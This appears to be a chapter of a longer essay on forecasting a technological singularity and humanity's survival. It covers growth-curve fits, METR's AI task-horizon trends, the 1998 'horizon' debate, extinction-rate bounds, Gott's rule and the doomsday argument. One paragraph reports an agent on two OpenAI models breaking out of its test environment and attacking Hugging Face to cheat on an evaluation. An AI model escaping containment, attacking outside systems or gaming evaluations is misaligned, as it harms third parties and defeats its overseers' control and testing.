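Another reason for caution is that the curve, extended backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The researchers who proposed the formula replied that it applied only to people who could communicate. That restriction is sensible, but if the formula could fail in the past because its assumptions did not hold, it could fail in the future for the same reason.

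The doomsday formula was poorly calibrated, but its failure did not show that future population was unknowable. A forecaster with a better model could predict population beyond the point where the hyperbola broke down. In 1958 the United Nations used assumptions about births and deaths to project a population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, which was closer to the actual 6.1 billion than the formula's 6.9 billion.

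### Other fitted dates

The historian Henry Adams ran such a curve to infinity before von Foerster did. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended the pattern to thought. In 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices*, fitted population and economic data and got a date of 2052, give or take ten years. Forty years of new data had moved the date so far that this range does not overlap with von Foerster's. Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and took this as a sign that growth was already departing from the curve to infinity and that a transition to a new regime had begun.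 That may be right, but it makes their date hard to test, because a slowdown well before 2052 counts in favour of the theory.

The model in David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC and allows for random shocks, so it gives a range of dates at which output could become infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman saw the infinity as a sign that the human economy might be unstable, not as a literal prediction. When he added the depletion of natural resources to the model, growth could end in collapse. This result is more informative for a survival forecast than the date, because it shows that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the outcome.

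The same kind of history also fits a model in which output never becomes infinite. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew roughly a hundred times faster in each period than in the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that another, faster period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. That would be a technological singularity by most definitions, even though output would remain finite.

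In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs that would come before explosive growth, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. On the whole, he found that a singularity was not near. Most of his data predate the present generation of AI systems, so his results are better evidence about the years he studied than about the late 2020s.

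Some dates come from lists of great events instead of economic data. The forecaster Theodore Modis compiled 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used them as evidence that change is accelerating. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) assumes that all the milestones are equally important and that complexity is higher when the next one comes sooner. Modis fitted the list with an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. Both matched the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the most recent point.

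The exponential curve implied new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis counted none of them. The logistic curve gives the next two in about 2033 and 2078, with change slowing after that. His "exponential" is actually a hyperbola in time, because it grows by a fixed factor per milestone, not per year, and the milestones come faster as complexity rises. The gaps between its predicted dates shrink by about half each time, so the dates converge in the early 2020s.

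People can disagree about what counts as a milestone. Someone who considers the AI systems of the 2020s comparable to the internet would say that Modis has missed one. One milestone is still short of the five the exponential required, but it would also count against the logistic, which predicted none before 2033. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to the same list and got a singularity date of 2029. He too expected acceleration to give way to slower growth at about that time. Depending on the curve, the same 28 events can therefore give a singularity date that has already passed without one, a date of 2029, or no singularity.

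### Acceleration without infinity

Even steadily shortening doubling times do not imply a date at which growth becomes infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general condition. If a capability A grows at the rate f(A), the time it needs to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the present level of A to infinity

Growth has a finite-time singularity only if this integral is finite. It is finite for f(A) = A² but infinite for f(A) = A log A, even though A still outgrows every exponential in the second case. When f(A) = A log A, successive doublings take times roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The doublings keep getting quicker, but their total time has no upper limit, so A does not reach infinity at any date. When f(A) = A², growth is hyperbolic and the times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on,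 which add up to 2.

Ord also considers how long each round takes when AI systems help to build better ones. Infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite period only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. If designing, training and testing a new system always takes at least a month, capability may grow very fast but cannot reach infinity in a finite time. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time in the versions of their model that include a fixed delay, however short.

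In Li and colleagues' main model, improvements arrive at random, and arrive faster as capability rises. The model therefore gives a range of dates for the singularity, and the uncertainty stays large relative to the time remaining, however close the singularity is. They also calculate how soon an ideal observer, who sees every improvement and knows the alternatives exactly, could distinguish this process from steady exponential growth. With the growth values they use for illustration, improvements of 10 percent each and a 5 percent chance of error, the observer would need to see about 29 improvements, by which time about two-thirds of the expected time to the singularity would have passed. Real observers have messier data and would need longer, so failing to detect acceleration early is not strong evidence that it is absent.

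### The doubling time of AI task lengths

The most closely watched growth curve in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as how long a human expert needs to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with seven months in METR's original estimate from March 2025.

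These figures cover different periods, so they do not by themselves show the shortening that a hyperbola requires. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. November's 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. METR also revised its tasks in January, which partly explains why its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. There is good evidence that progress has been faster since about 2023 than before, but it does not show that each doubling took less time than the one before.

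METR compared the curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead fits METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, though it accepts that continued exponential growth is plausible. METR replies that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can move the predicted ceiling enormously. Anyone who uses the early part of a hyperbola to predict when it reaches infinity has the same problem.

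A doubling time alone barely narrows down the date at which a growth curve would reach infinity. If task length followed the simple hyperbola 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at date T, a doubling time of 3.6 months would put T 7.2 months away, in the middle of 2027. If it followed 1/(T − t)¹⁰, the same doubling time would put T in 2031. If growth is exponential, there is no such date, because the curve never becomes infinite. To choose between these curves, we would need to know how quickly the doubling time is changing, which is what the data show least clearly.

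AI time horizons also have a problem with their unit of measurement, which is a practical example of Walsh's point about measurement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates the time horizon of GPT-4, released in early 2023, at under 4 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, at about an hour. Models passed through the easier range during those two years, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale.

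Other checks had mixed results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, though the horizons could change by more than a factor of two. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those in the companies' data. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI capability, but these mostly concern programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations designed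 by AI to be useful. Fast growth in one kind of task need not mean that AI's ability to improve AI is growing equally fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence for a feedback loop. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), summarises it as finding that capabilities at the company improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI's own contribution is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the explanation. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also notes that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy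 ones, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. This distinction seems right. One doubling of the pace could be the start of a hyperbola, or a shift from one exponential to a faster one, as in Hanson's history. The evidence from late 2026 makes a technological singularity more likely but doesn't favour a finite-time one.

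### Infinity and survival

A growth formula that reaches infinity at a certain date must fail by then, since no real population or economy is infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects otherwise, and compares these infinities to those in physics, which show where some new process must take over. A hyperbola might still describe an enormous rise in AI capability before it fails, but it doesn't describe what takes over, and after T the simple hyperbola gives a negative population.

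To forecast survival from a growth curve, we must also assume how growth affects the hazard rate for extinction. Suppose the hazard rate is now 0.001 a year and technological capability follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 100 years. If better technology makes people safer, so that the hazard rate is inversely proportional to capability, the accumulated hazard over the century is 0.05 and the chance of survival is about 95 percent. If better technology is more dangerous, so that the hazard rate is proportional to capability, the same curve gives a 63 percent chance of surviving 99 years and no chance of surviving 100. The drop from 63 percent to zero occurs in the final year, when the curve is least likely to be right.

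## The objection that a singularity is only an observer's horizon

Some of the people who answered Vinge in 1998 thought that the limit of foresight depends on who is looking, unlike the date given by a hyperbola, which is the same for everyone who fits the same curve to the same data. Alexander Chislenko, one of the thirteen commentators, preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity". He wrote that a horizon implies an observer and has many possible points of entry and an "ever-elusive position". He thought that most people had already reached their own singularity, since they had no useful model of how technology and society were changing. If he was right, the limit is a fact about observers, who may be able to move it by learning.

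Damien Sullivan wrote in his comment that progress is bewildering to people who stand still while it happens, such as isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society. But he found it implausible that the people causing the changes would be unable to follow them, because they keep revising their ideas to fit. He thought everyone else could probably keep up too, though perhaps only with a much better education.

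In *The Singularity*, a mailing-list message from July 1998, Sullivan (1998) distinguished failing to predict how things turn out from being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. The first is normal, since people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. The second would be new, and he saw no sign of it. In a September message, which Hanson included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Sullivan suggested that the singularity had already happened. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and he credited language, money, writing and law with already enabling companies to produce things too complicated for any one mind.

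Michael Lorrey took this objection furthest in a message to Hanson's discussion on 16 September. He called the singularity "the horizon of any man's vision of the future". It seems to get closer as computers improve, but people who approach it also become more intelligent and so see further. Lorrey concluded that nobody will ever reach it. Observers at every level consider themselves human and regard those far ahead of them as superhuman. He thought that to some people alive in 1998, the members of the mailing list were already past the singularity.

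Another member, den Otter, replied in Hanson's discussion that if the singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, it will happen at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away, regardless of how far ahead people can see as they approach it. He and Lorrey could both be right, since den Otter was talking about an event and Lorrey about foresight.

### The view from a smooth curve

In 2006 the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, applied the idea to exponential growth. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve seems to rise vertically at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. Philip Winston illustrated this with a series of charts. Each time he extended the curve by ten years, the part that had looked vertical became nearly flat, and the curve looked vertical at the new edge instead. Kelly called the singularity a "traveling mirage" that moves along with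 us.

Kelly also used a chart of Kurzweil's that shows great events arriving faster and faster. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended its line to the present, which made the singularity appear to be happening now, and Kelly thought Benjamin Franklin would have got the same result in 1800. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) correctly called the extension invalid because the chart's time axis was logarithmic. Such an axis measures years back from the present and stretches out the recent ones without limit, so the line always ends at the present, whatever the pattern of growth.

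Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a single moment. But he pointed out that equal steps on the curve can have very unequal effects. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but affected far more people. This matters for survival forecasts because some dangers depend on the level a technology has reached. A weapon that can kill everyone is equally dangerous whether the curve looks steep or flat to the people living at the time.

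Kelly also argued that nobody can perceive a great transition from inside it. He imagined a prehistoric man by a campfire who tries and fails to make his friends understand that they are talking. Kelly expected life to seem ordinary over the next hundred years, "certainly not cataclysmic". After he republished the essay, a reader objected in 2026 that the argument works only for smooth exponentials. In a phase transition, such as water freezing, a steady change in one quantity suddenly reorganises the whole system. A reply that appears to be Kelly's own conceded the point and added that a phase transition could come "any day now". With that concession, his argument gives no assurance against sudden change.

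Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a similar experience in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and that wonders soon become routine. He asked readers to compare how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what the five years in between had actually been like. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, even as intelligence and energy became abundant.

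By July 2026 Altman was saying on a podcast that we are now "in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The industry analyst Brian Jackson did not consider this a singularity, because the models were still working on a task that people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. Vinge had allowed for such disputes in his 2005 slides, saying that people might disagree about exactly when a soft takeoff began and ended.

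Not everyone close to the work finds it so easy to take in. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described "a sense of vertigo" on looking at a graph of AI models' scores on more than 40 benchmarks. Clark (2026) explained in *Import AI 458* that he knew a little about what lay behind the graph. He was thinking about what comes next, so his reaction fits Altman's remark about looking forward. Neither man's feelings are much evidence about survival, because people can find a period ordinary while the hazard rate is rising.

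### Vinge's reply

Hanson forwarded Vinge's answer to the mailing list on 19 September 1998. Vinge agreed that "a person who becomes greater than human" would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, and he liked that the word implies ongoing change. He still preferred "singularity", partly because of the size of the change. "Horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with. He thought the coming change would very likely be closer to the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He added, however, that augmented participants "might take it in stride".

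Vinge's other reason was that talk of a horizon assumes that the traveller who arrives is the same one who set out. He compared the change to an embryo of four cells growing into a child. Someone could argue that the embryo has merely been enhanced, and the child certainly includes it, but the change seemed to him too large for a word like "horizon". He also considered computer systems spread over many machines, in which processes change constantly. If some of those processes had human or greater abilities, he expected the idea of a lasting self to become strange. That made it hard for him to see the change as "us" simply moving on to better things.

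The argument from size is weak against Lorrey, who would reply that the change is enormous only for those who do not take part in it. The argument from identity is stronger, and it directly affects survival forecasts. If people changed in a hundred small steps and still regarded themselves as human after each one, nobody along the way would report that humanity had ended, even if the beings at the last step had almost nothing in common with those at the first. If "human" means whatever the observer is, as in Lorrey's view, humanity survives in every future that still contains an observer.

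Chislenko wrote that changing familiar things beyond recognition looks much like destroying them, even when the change is an improvement. He called such change "death forward" and proposed that people give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as processes. People can adopt this view, but it changes what they are forecasting.

### How fast a horizon recedes

In January 1999 another member of the list asked Dan Clemmensen how he planned to advance the singularity if it was a horizon that would recede as he approached. In *Major Technologies*, Clemmensen (1999) replied that the horizon recedes if growth is exponential, but not if it is hyperbolic or comes in a sudden jump. He considered the jump the most realistic of the three but did not say why.

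We can check his claim with a simple definition. Suppose an observer can make useful forecasts until some quantity, such as technological capability, has grown tenfold. The horizon is then the time until it does so. For a quantity that doubles every 20 years, that time is

20 × log₂ 10 ≈ 66 years

The answer is the same whenever the observer asks. On the hyperbola C/(T − t), which reaches infinity at date T, the quantity grows tenfold when the time remaining shrinks to a tenth, so the horizon is 0.9 × (T − t). The table also includes a quantity that stays level until T and then jumps a hundredfold.

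| Years left until T | Horizon on the exponential | Horizon on the hyperbola | Horizon before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 years | 54 years | 60 years |
| 30 | 66 years | 27 years | 30 years |
| 6 | 66 years | 5.4 years | 6 years |

Clemmensen was right that a horizon stays a constant distance ahead only on an exponential curve. On a hyperbola it moves forward, but much more slowly than the observer. When 60 years remain, the observer can see to within 6 years of T. Fifty-four years later, the observer can see to within about 7 months of T, so the horizon has advanced by less than five and a half years. Lorrey's statement that the singularity is always in the future would be true on this curve until T, but it would give no reassurance, because the observer still reaches T.

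Better forecasting also extends an observer's horizon much less on a hyperbola than on an exponential. If observers learned to forecast through a hundredfold change instead of a tenfold one, their horizon on the exponential would double to 133 years. On the hyperbola, with 6 years left before the singularity, it would grow only from 5.4 years to 5.94.

The calculation looks different to someone whose own thinking speeds up along with the curve. Suppose a person thinks at normal speed when 60 years remain, and always thinks at a speed proportional to the height of the hyperbola. The 54 calendar years to the first horizon would then feel like

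60 × ln 10 ≈ 138 years

When 6 years remain, this person thinks ten times as fast, so the 5.4 years to the next horizon again feel like 138. The horizon never seems to get closer. Lorrey's picture can therefore be accurate for participants even on a hyperbola, while people who think at the old speed see the horizon getting closer.

The objection depends heavily on whose intelligence increases. Lorrey assumed that people would amplify their own intelligence as they approached the singularity. If machines improve and people do not, the horizon recedes for people only as far as the machines can tell them what lies ahead.

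Even exponential growth shortens the horizon if it switches to a faster rate. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the length of task that AI systems can do would grow tenfold in about 23 months. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months, that would take about a year. The choice of ten is arbitrary. Growth that followed a hyperbola for only part of the way to T would still leave forecasters with much less warning than they used to have, although nothing real can follow one all the way.

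### Two kinds of horizon

Chislenko and Lorrey had in mind something like a sailor's horizon, which moves with the ship and so can never be reached. Kurzweil took his metaphor from black holes, whose event horizon stays where it is as a traveller approaches and can be crossed. Altman did the same when he opened his essay by declaring that we are "past the event horizon". That doesn't fit well with his claim that the future always looks vertical from wherever we stand, which describes a horizon that moves with us and that nobody can get past.

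An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing, not even light, can escape. The singularity is deeper inside. Lumen Learning's online astronomy textbook chapter *24.5 Black Holes* describes it as having infinite density and zero volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity more generally as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. Nothing breaks down at the event horizon. Someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing it, and physicists can calculate what would happen to them afterwards until they were very near the singularity.

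Writers have drawn opposite lessons from this. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, compares our inability to foresee what follows superintelligence with our inability to see into a black hole from outside. Kurzweil replied to Kelly that seeing past an event horizon is difficult, but that we can use our intelligence to infer what is inside, and can do the same for the world after a singularity. The physics supports Kurzweil's view. Nobody can observe the future in any case, so every forecast is an inference.

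The singularity itself is a better metaphor for the unpredictability thesis than the horizon, because at a singularity physical theory fails as well as the observer's view. It is also closer to what Vinge meant. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), traces his word to mathematics, and Eden traces it to black holes, but Vinge borrowed it from both fields. In 2005 he described a singularity in physics as a place where the rules change profoundly and what comes beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The word "intrinsically" goes against the horizon objection because it places the difficulty in the future itself. But the metaphor cannot show that our theories of minds and societies would fail in this way.

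### Insiders and outsiders

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) worked out what a singularity would be like for insiders, who are minds running as software in a virtual world, and for outsiders, who are biological humans watching at normal speed.

If extra computing power speeds up the insiders and their virtual surroundings equally, the insiders notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If the speed rises hyperbolically, they experience an infinite amount of time before the outside clock reaches T. Hutter observed that this reverses what happens at a black hole. An astronaut falling into a black hole reaches the singularity in a finite time by the astronaut's own clock, but seems to a distant observer to take forever to cross the event horizon.

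At first the outsiders could record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually their equipment would fail to keep up, and they could measure only crude physical properties such as heat. What they did record might look like random noise, because data compressed as far as possible is indistinguishable from noise. Hutter thought it possible that neither group would ever observe an intelligence explosion. He called his scenarios caricatures and expected an actual virtual world to contain a mixture of faster and slower minds.

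The outsiders' survival depends mainly on where the extra computing power comes from. In what Hutter called an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and the outsiders can watch in safety. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. The outsiders then have to compete with them for resources, and can probably only flee. If the expansion approaches the speed of light, they cannot escape, and Hutter expected it to end or convert their existence. An outsider could understand this danger without following any of the insiders' thoughts.

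Joining the insiders might not help humans survive. Hutter argued that a brain linked to ever more powerful computers would contribute less and less until it became superfluous. He also expected insiders to compete for computing power, with the successful ones spreading and the others perishing.

Since the two groups live at different speeds, forecasters have to specify whose years they are using when they estimate survival. Suppose the insiders think a thousand times faster than we do. An asteroid impact that happens once in a million calendar years happens once in a billion of theirs, so by their own clock they are very safe from asteroids. But if they start a disastrous war once every thousand of their years, they start one about every calendar year, and outsiders who share their planet could die out very soon.

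### Forecasting from where we are

Even if people in 2100 will find it easy to forecast the year 2200, that does not help a forecaster who has to estimate now how likely humanity is to survive until then. Her forecast is still limited by what she can foresee, even if later observers will not share that limit. Expecting to learn more later does not improve her present estimate. For example, if she thinks future evidence is equally likely to move her estimate to 90 percent or to 10 percent, her estimate today should be 50 percent. She can postpone some decisions until she knows more, but others cannot wait.

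A series of observers does not solve the problem either. Ten successive observers, each able to see 66 years ahead, could together cover 660 years, but the first would know only the hazards of the first 66. As with Vinge's arms race, those hazards would give her an upper limit on the chance of surviving the whole period, but no lower limit.

The objection is more useful for comparing observers who are alive at the same time. If foresight depends on knowledge, some people can see further than others, and it is worth identifying and consulting them. AI systems might see further still. The objection also gives us a reason not to treat our present ignorance as permanent, so it counts against the claim that nobody before a singularity could know anything useful about what follows. That knowledge may still come too late, especially if growth is hyperbolic or comes in a jump.

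### Who gets to adapt

Altman wrote that people are "capable of adapting to almost anything", and pointed to how they found new jobs after the industrial revolution. This is good evidence about people who lived through that transition. But only survivors can look back on a transition and see it as gradual, so we would have such reports however dangerous the transition had been.

Sullivan's example is less comforting than the use he made of it. His extreme case of standing still was a chimpanzee that Cro-Magnon people, the early modern humans of Europe, were driving to extinction, which was a worse problem than any bewilderment it would have felt.

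Lorrey said that those left behind would always have "niches and reservations", as less technological peoples do today. Den Otter was "not so sure". He thought that people with and without modern technology are still one species with the same basic traits, whereas superintelligences would be like completely alien life. Lorrey's comparison is also weak because many peoples who met more powerful societies did not survive. Emmanuel Charpentier said in Hanson's discussion that he totally agreed with Lorrey about the horizon, but admitted that the change would look like doom to him if he and his descendants had no part in it, or if it came very quickly or violently.

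In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. But Altman did attach a condition. The best path he could suggest began with solving the alignment problem and only then moved on to making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He didn't put a probability on success, so his essay is mostly a forecast of what life will be like if things go well. Survivors could be 95 percent likely to find the change manageable whether the chance of anyone surviving was 95 percent or 5 percent.

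## Survival records and the hazard rate after a transition

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, and some forecasters use this record to estimate our chances of surviving the next thousand or million years. They do so even though anyone who studies the record must belong to a species that survived. Their estimates differ widely because each depends on an assumption about how past survival relates to future survival.

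### How much natural danger the record rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given how long humanity has survived. Because they worked from survival time, they could include dangers that nobody has identified, which a list of asteroids and volcanoes would miss.

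"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" (2019) assumes a constant hazard rate. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long is about one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it is one in ten. The paper concludes that the natural risk is almost certainly below the first rate and probably below the second. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the second limit drops to 1 in 870,000.

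These figures give the chance of our survival record if the risk is high. The chance that the risk is high also depends on what a person believed beforehand. But the record is about a million times less likely under a risk of 1 in 14,000 than under a negligible risk, so only someone who was almost certain of the higher risk to begin with could still believe in it.

One worry is that if people needed a very long time to develop science, anyone able to date fossils would find a long history of survival, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the step to scientific observation in four ways. In the simplest model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. Suppose it takes a million years on average, while extinction takes a thousand. Nearly all such species die out before they have any scientists, but the few that succeed do so after only about a thousand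 years, so their scientists would see a much shorter record than ours. Even if the step is extremely rare, correcting for this effect only moves the limits from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

The limits no longer hold if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. Every species with scientists would then have a record at least that long, so ours would give us almost no information about the hazard rate. Two of the other models give a similar result when their settings make early science nearly impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered such settings overconfident, because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. That is reasonable, although people who make art may still be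 far from being able to date fossils.

This bias hardly affects the survival records of other species, so they can serve as a check. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The higher estimates for mammals are about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in the last 541 million years. These all imply annual rates well below 1 in 14,000.

The limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought human-made risks were probably larger. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds for 1962 implies an extinction risk that year of more than four times the highest limit. The record for a new danger starts only when the danger appears, so superintelligence has none. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and at the one-in-ten level a record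 of that length excludes only risks above about 1 in 35 a year.

A singularity would break the assumption of a constant hazard rate, but the rate could either rise or fall. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022), a paper on the search for alien technology, points out that humans are the first species on Earth able to prevent their own extinction, for instance by diverting asteroids. The upper limit on natural extinction risk would still hold if such abilities lowered that risk, since it is only a maximum, but it does not cover new dangers.

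### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a forecasting method that does not assume a constant hazard. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalled visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at no special point in the wall's history, so it had an even chance of lasting between one third and three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. The wall fell 20 years later, within that range.

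Let r be the fraction of a thing's lifetime that has passed when someone observes it. Its future is then (1 − r)/r times as long as its past. If the moment of observation is not special, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 95 percent probability that r lies between 0.025 and 0.975 and that the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species that is 200,000 years old, that range is about 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

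More generally, the chance that something will last at least another Y times its current age is 1/(1 + Y). This gives humanity a 17 percent chance of surviving another million years and a 99.95 percent chance of surviving another century. Gott's rule implies a very low risk of extinction in the near future because it doesn't account for nuclear weapons, AI or any other recent change.

Gott tested the rule on the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day he published it in 1993. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the predicted range. In *Space Longevity*, he reported a success rate of 94.55 percent for the 313 world leaders in power on that day.

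The physicist Carlton Caves argued in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that Gott's rule is a trivial fact about a large collection of things of all ages, namely that 95 percent of them are in the middle 95 percent of their lifetimes. Once we know the age of a particular thing, the forecast depends on what we know about how long such things last. For a president who has been in office for one day, the rule gives a 97.5 percent chance that she will be gone within 39 days. Nobody should believe that, even though the rule may work well for 313 leaders taken together.

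Gott could reply that her first day is a special moment. He accepted such exceptions, saying that wedding guests should not use the rule to forecast how long the marriage will last, because they are there to see it begin. He thought the rule most useful where no statistics on lifetimes exist, as with the human race. But Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, objected that we have plenty of other information about humanity's prospects, all of which the rule leaves out.

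A singularity would break the assumption that we are observing humanity at a typical moment. Gott anticipated this objection. He wrote that some people might think computers and genetic engineering make our time special, since they could lead to intelligent machines that last a billion years. In that case, he asked, "Why am I not an intelligent machine?" He argued that nearly all observers would live after the discovery, so it would be very surprising to find oneself just before it.

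This is a reason to start out sceptical, but evidence can overcome it. A lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, yet a winner can still have good grounds for believing she has won when the letter arrives. If humanity has machine successors, somebody has to live just before them. Gott's question also assumes that he could have been an intelligent machine, which is much of what people dispute about the doomsday argument.

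Bostrom argued that the rule should count births instead of years, because population has grown so much that a randomly chosen human is likely to live late in the species' history. About 60 billion people had been born by the time he wrote, which gives a 95 percent range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births. If the population holds steady at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, the rule gives a 75 percent chance that births will end within 1,200 years. When it counts years, it gives a 75 percent chance of an end within 600,000 years.

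A singularity could make time measured in births diverge much further from time measured in years. Bostrom (2009) estimated in *The Future of Humanity* that copying a human mind running on a computer might take minutes or hours. If each copy counts as a birth and a billion appear every day, 2.3 trillion births take a little over six years. If people instead live for a thousand years each, a population of 12 billion needs about 190,000 years for the same number of births.

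### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter first thought of the doomsday argument but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that each person should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their reference class, meaning the observers they consider comparable to themselves.

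Bostrom illustrated it with two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live: 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose that, from what we know about wars, asteroids and so on, we give the smaller total a probability of 5 percent and the larger one 95 percent. Each of us then considers our birth rank, which is about 60 billion. If the total is 200 billion, the chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion. If the total is 200 trillion, the chance is a thousand times smaller. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the smaller total becomes

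(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 98%

The same reasoning applies to two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding balls numbered 1 to a million. Someone who draws ball number 7 from one of them should be nearly certain that it came from the urn with ten balls.

Leslie emphasised that the argument only shifts probabilities. If we had given the smaller total a one-in-a-million chance, the argument would raise it to just one in a thousand. A small total also does not necessarily mean an early end, since a small population could last a very long time.

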